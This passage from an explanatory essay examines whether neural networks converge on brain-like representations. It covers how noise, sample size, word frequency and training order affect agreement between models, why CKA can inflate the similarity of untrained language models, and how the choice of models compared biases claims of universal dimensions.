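Mahner and colleagues cite a large 2024 comparison by Colin Conwell and others as evidence that training data and objective often matter more than architecture for a network's similarity to brains and behaviour. But the results also depend on how similarity is measured. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, better image classifiers were more like the brain, up to a point, on one widely used benchmark. Another study, which compared patterns of similarity,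 found that more complex models were less like the brain.

### Amount, noise and order of data

Networks can also differ because each receives its own limited sample of the same world. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied identical networks that learn the same rule from separate, noisy samples. For a simple linear network, they derived a formula for the correlation ρ between what two such networks learn. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input variables, and let S be the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Then

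ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α is above 1, and
ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α is below 1.

| Examples per input variable | ρ when S = 1 | ρ when S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Less noise always makes the networks more alike, but more data can temporarily make them less alike. When there are about as many examples as input variables, each network can only just fit its examples, and fitting their noise distorts its weights. With more examples, the noise averages out. Umar and Laio found a similar temporary drop in agreement in nonlinear networks and with real data. Spencer would expect the eventual agreement, but these networks shared an architecture and an objective, so the data had no conflicting biases to overcome.

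Word frequency also seems to affect how similarly language models represent words. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared pairs of models on English words and found more agreement about common words than rare ones. The pattern is consistent with noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. Common words may also differ from rare ones in other ways that make them easier to represent alike.

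The order of training can have a lasting effect too. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small networks with different training histories that then received the same training on handwritten digits. Their accuracy converged, but their representations still differed after 50,000 updates. The experiment used one small architecture and an easy task, and the representations might have converged with more training.

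### Untrained language models

Training can make networks less alike. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained, randomly initialized models. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

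CKA probably exaggerates the difference. Two models with 3,200 numbers per vector would score about 0.8 on 800 problems even if their vectors were random and unrelated. Training tends to concentrate a network's variation in fewer directions, which reduces this inflation, so it may raise untrained models' scores more. But the nearest-neighbour score, which largely avoids the problem, was also higher for untrained models (0.592 compared with 0.435), so inflation doesn't explain the whole result.

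The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Usama and Chang also report that trained models scored 0.830 on problems most of them solved and 0.897 on problems most of them failed, but don't explain why both scores are higher than the overall score of 0.612. Part of the gap may be due to sample size, since CKA is inflated more with fewer inputs and each group had only a little over 200 problems.

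Untrained models can also agree because of their inputs rather than their architecture. For example, if a network gives each word a random vector and represents a problem by adding up the vectors of its words, problems that share many words will have similar vectors, whichever random vectors the network uses. Two such networks will therefore agree on which problems are similar, because both preserve the overlap in wording.

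In vision, Chen and Bonner similarly found that untrained networks shared many dimensions, but these reflected simple features such as broad changes in brightness, and were much less like the brain than the dimensions that trained networks shared. Training might therefore make networks less alike in how they represent superficial features and more alike in how they represent what the inputs mean. A single similarity score can't distinguish these two effects.

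### Which networks researchers compare

A dimension is universal only relative to a collection of networks. Chen and Bonner point out that if researchers trained many networks to count the red pixels in an image, the number of red pixels would be a universal dimension of that collection. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours systems suited to tasks that people find useful.

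Object classification may have produced the most universal dimensions partly because so many of the 162 models were trained to recognize objects. In a collection of 90 networks that recognize objects and 10 that estimate distances, a dimension useful only for estimating distances can recur in at most 9 of the other 99 networks, while one useful only for recognizing objects can recur in 89. If the proportions were reversed, the distance dimension would seem nearly universal.

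In the team's checks, a random fifth of the models gave nearly the same ranking, and leaving out whole families changed it only moderately, so the ranking doesn't depend on a few unusual models. The checks can't correct a bias in the whole collection, because every smaller sample comes from it.

People's interests also shape the data, much as children's choices shape the video from their head cameras. The everyday photographs in Raugel's experiment included pictures from Instagram, and people usually photograph what matters to them.

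Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions may instead reflect the visual world itself. In support, they found that models with more universal dimensions better predicted both human similarity judgements and the activity of neurons in macaques. Macaques didn't evolve to label photographs, so a labelling objective alone is unlikely to explain their agreement with the networks. But macaques are primates like us, so the agreement could reflect either the structure of the world or the interests that primates share. A stronger test would include networks trained on images collected without a photographer's choices, for goals that people don't share, such as finding a mate the way a jewel beetle does.
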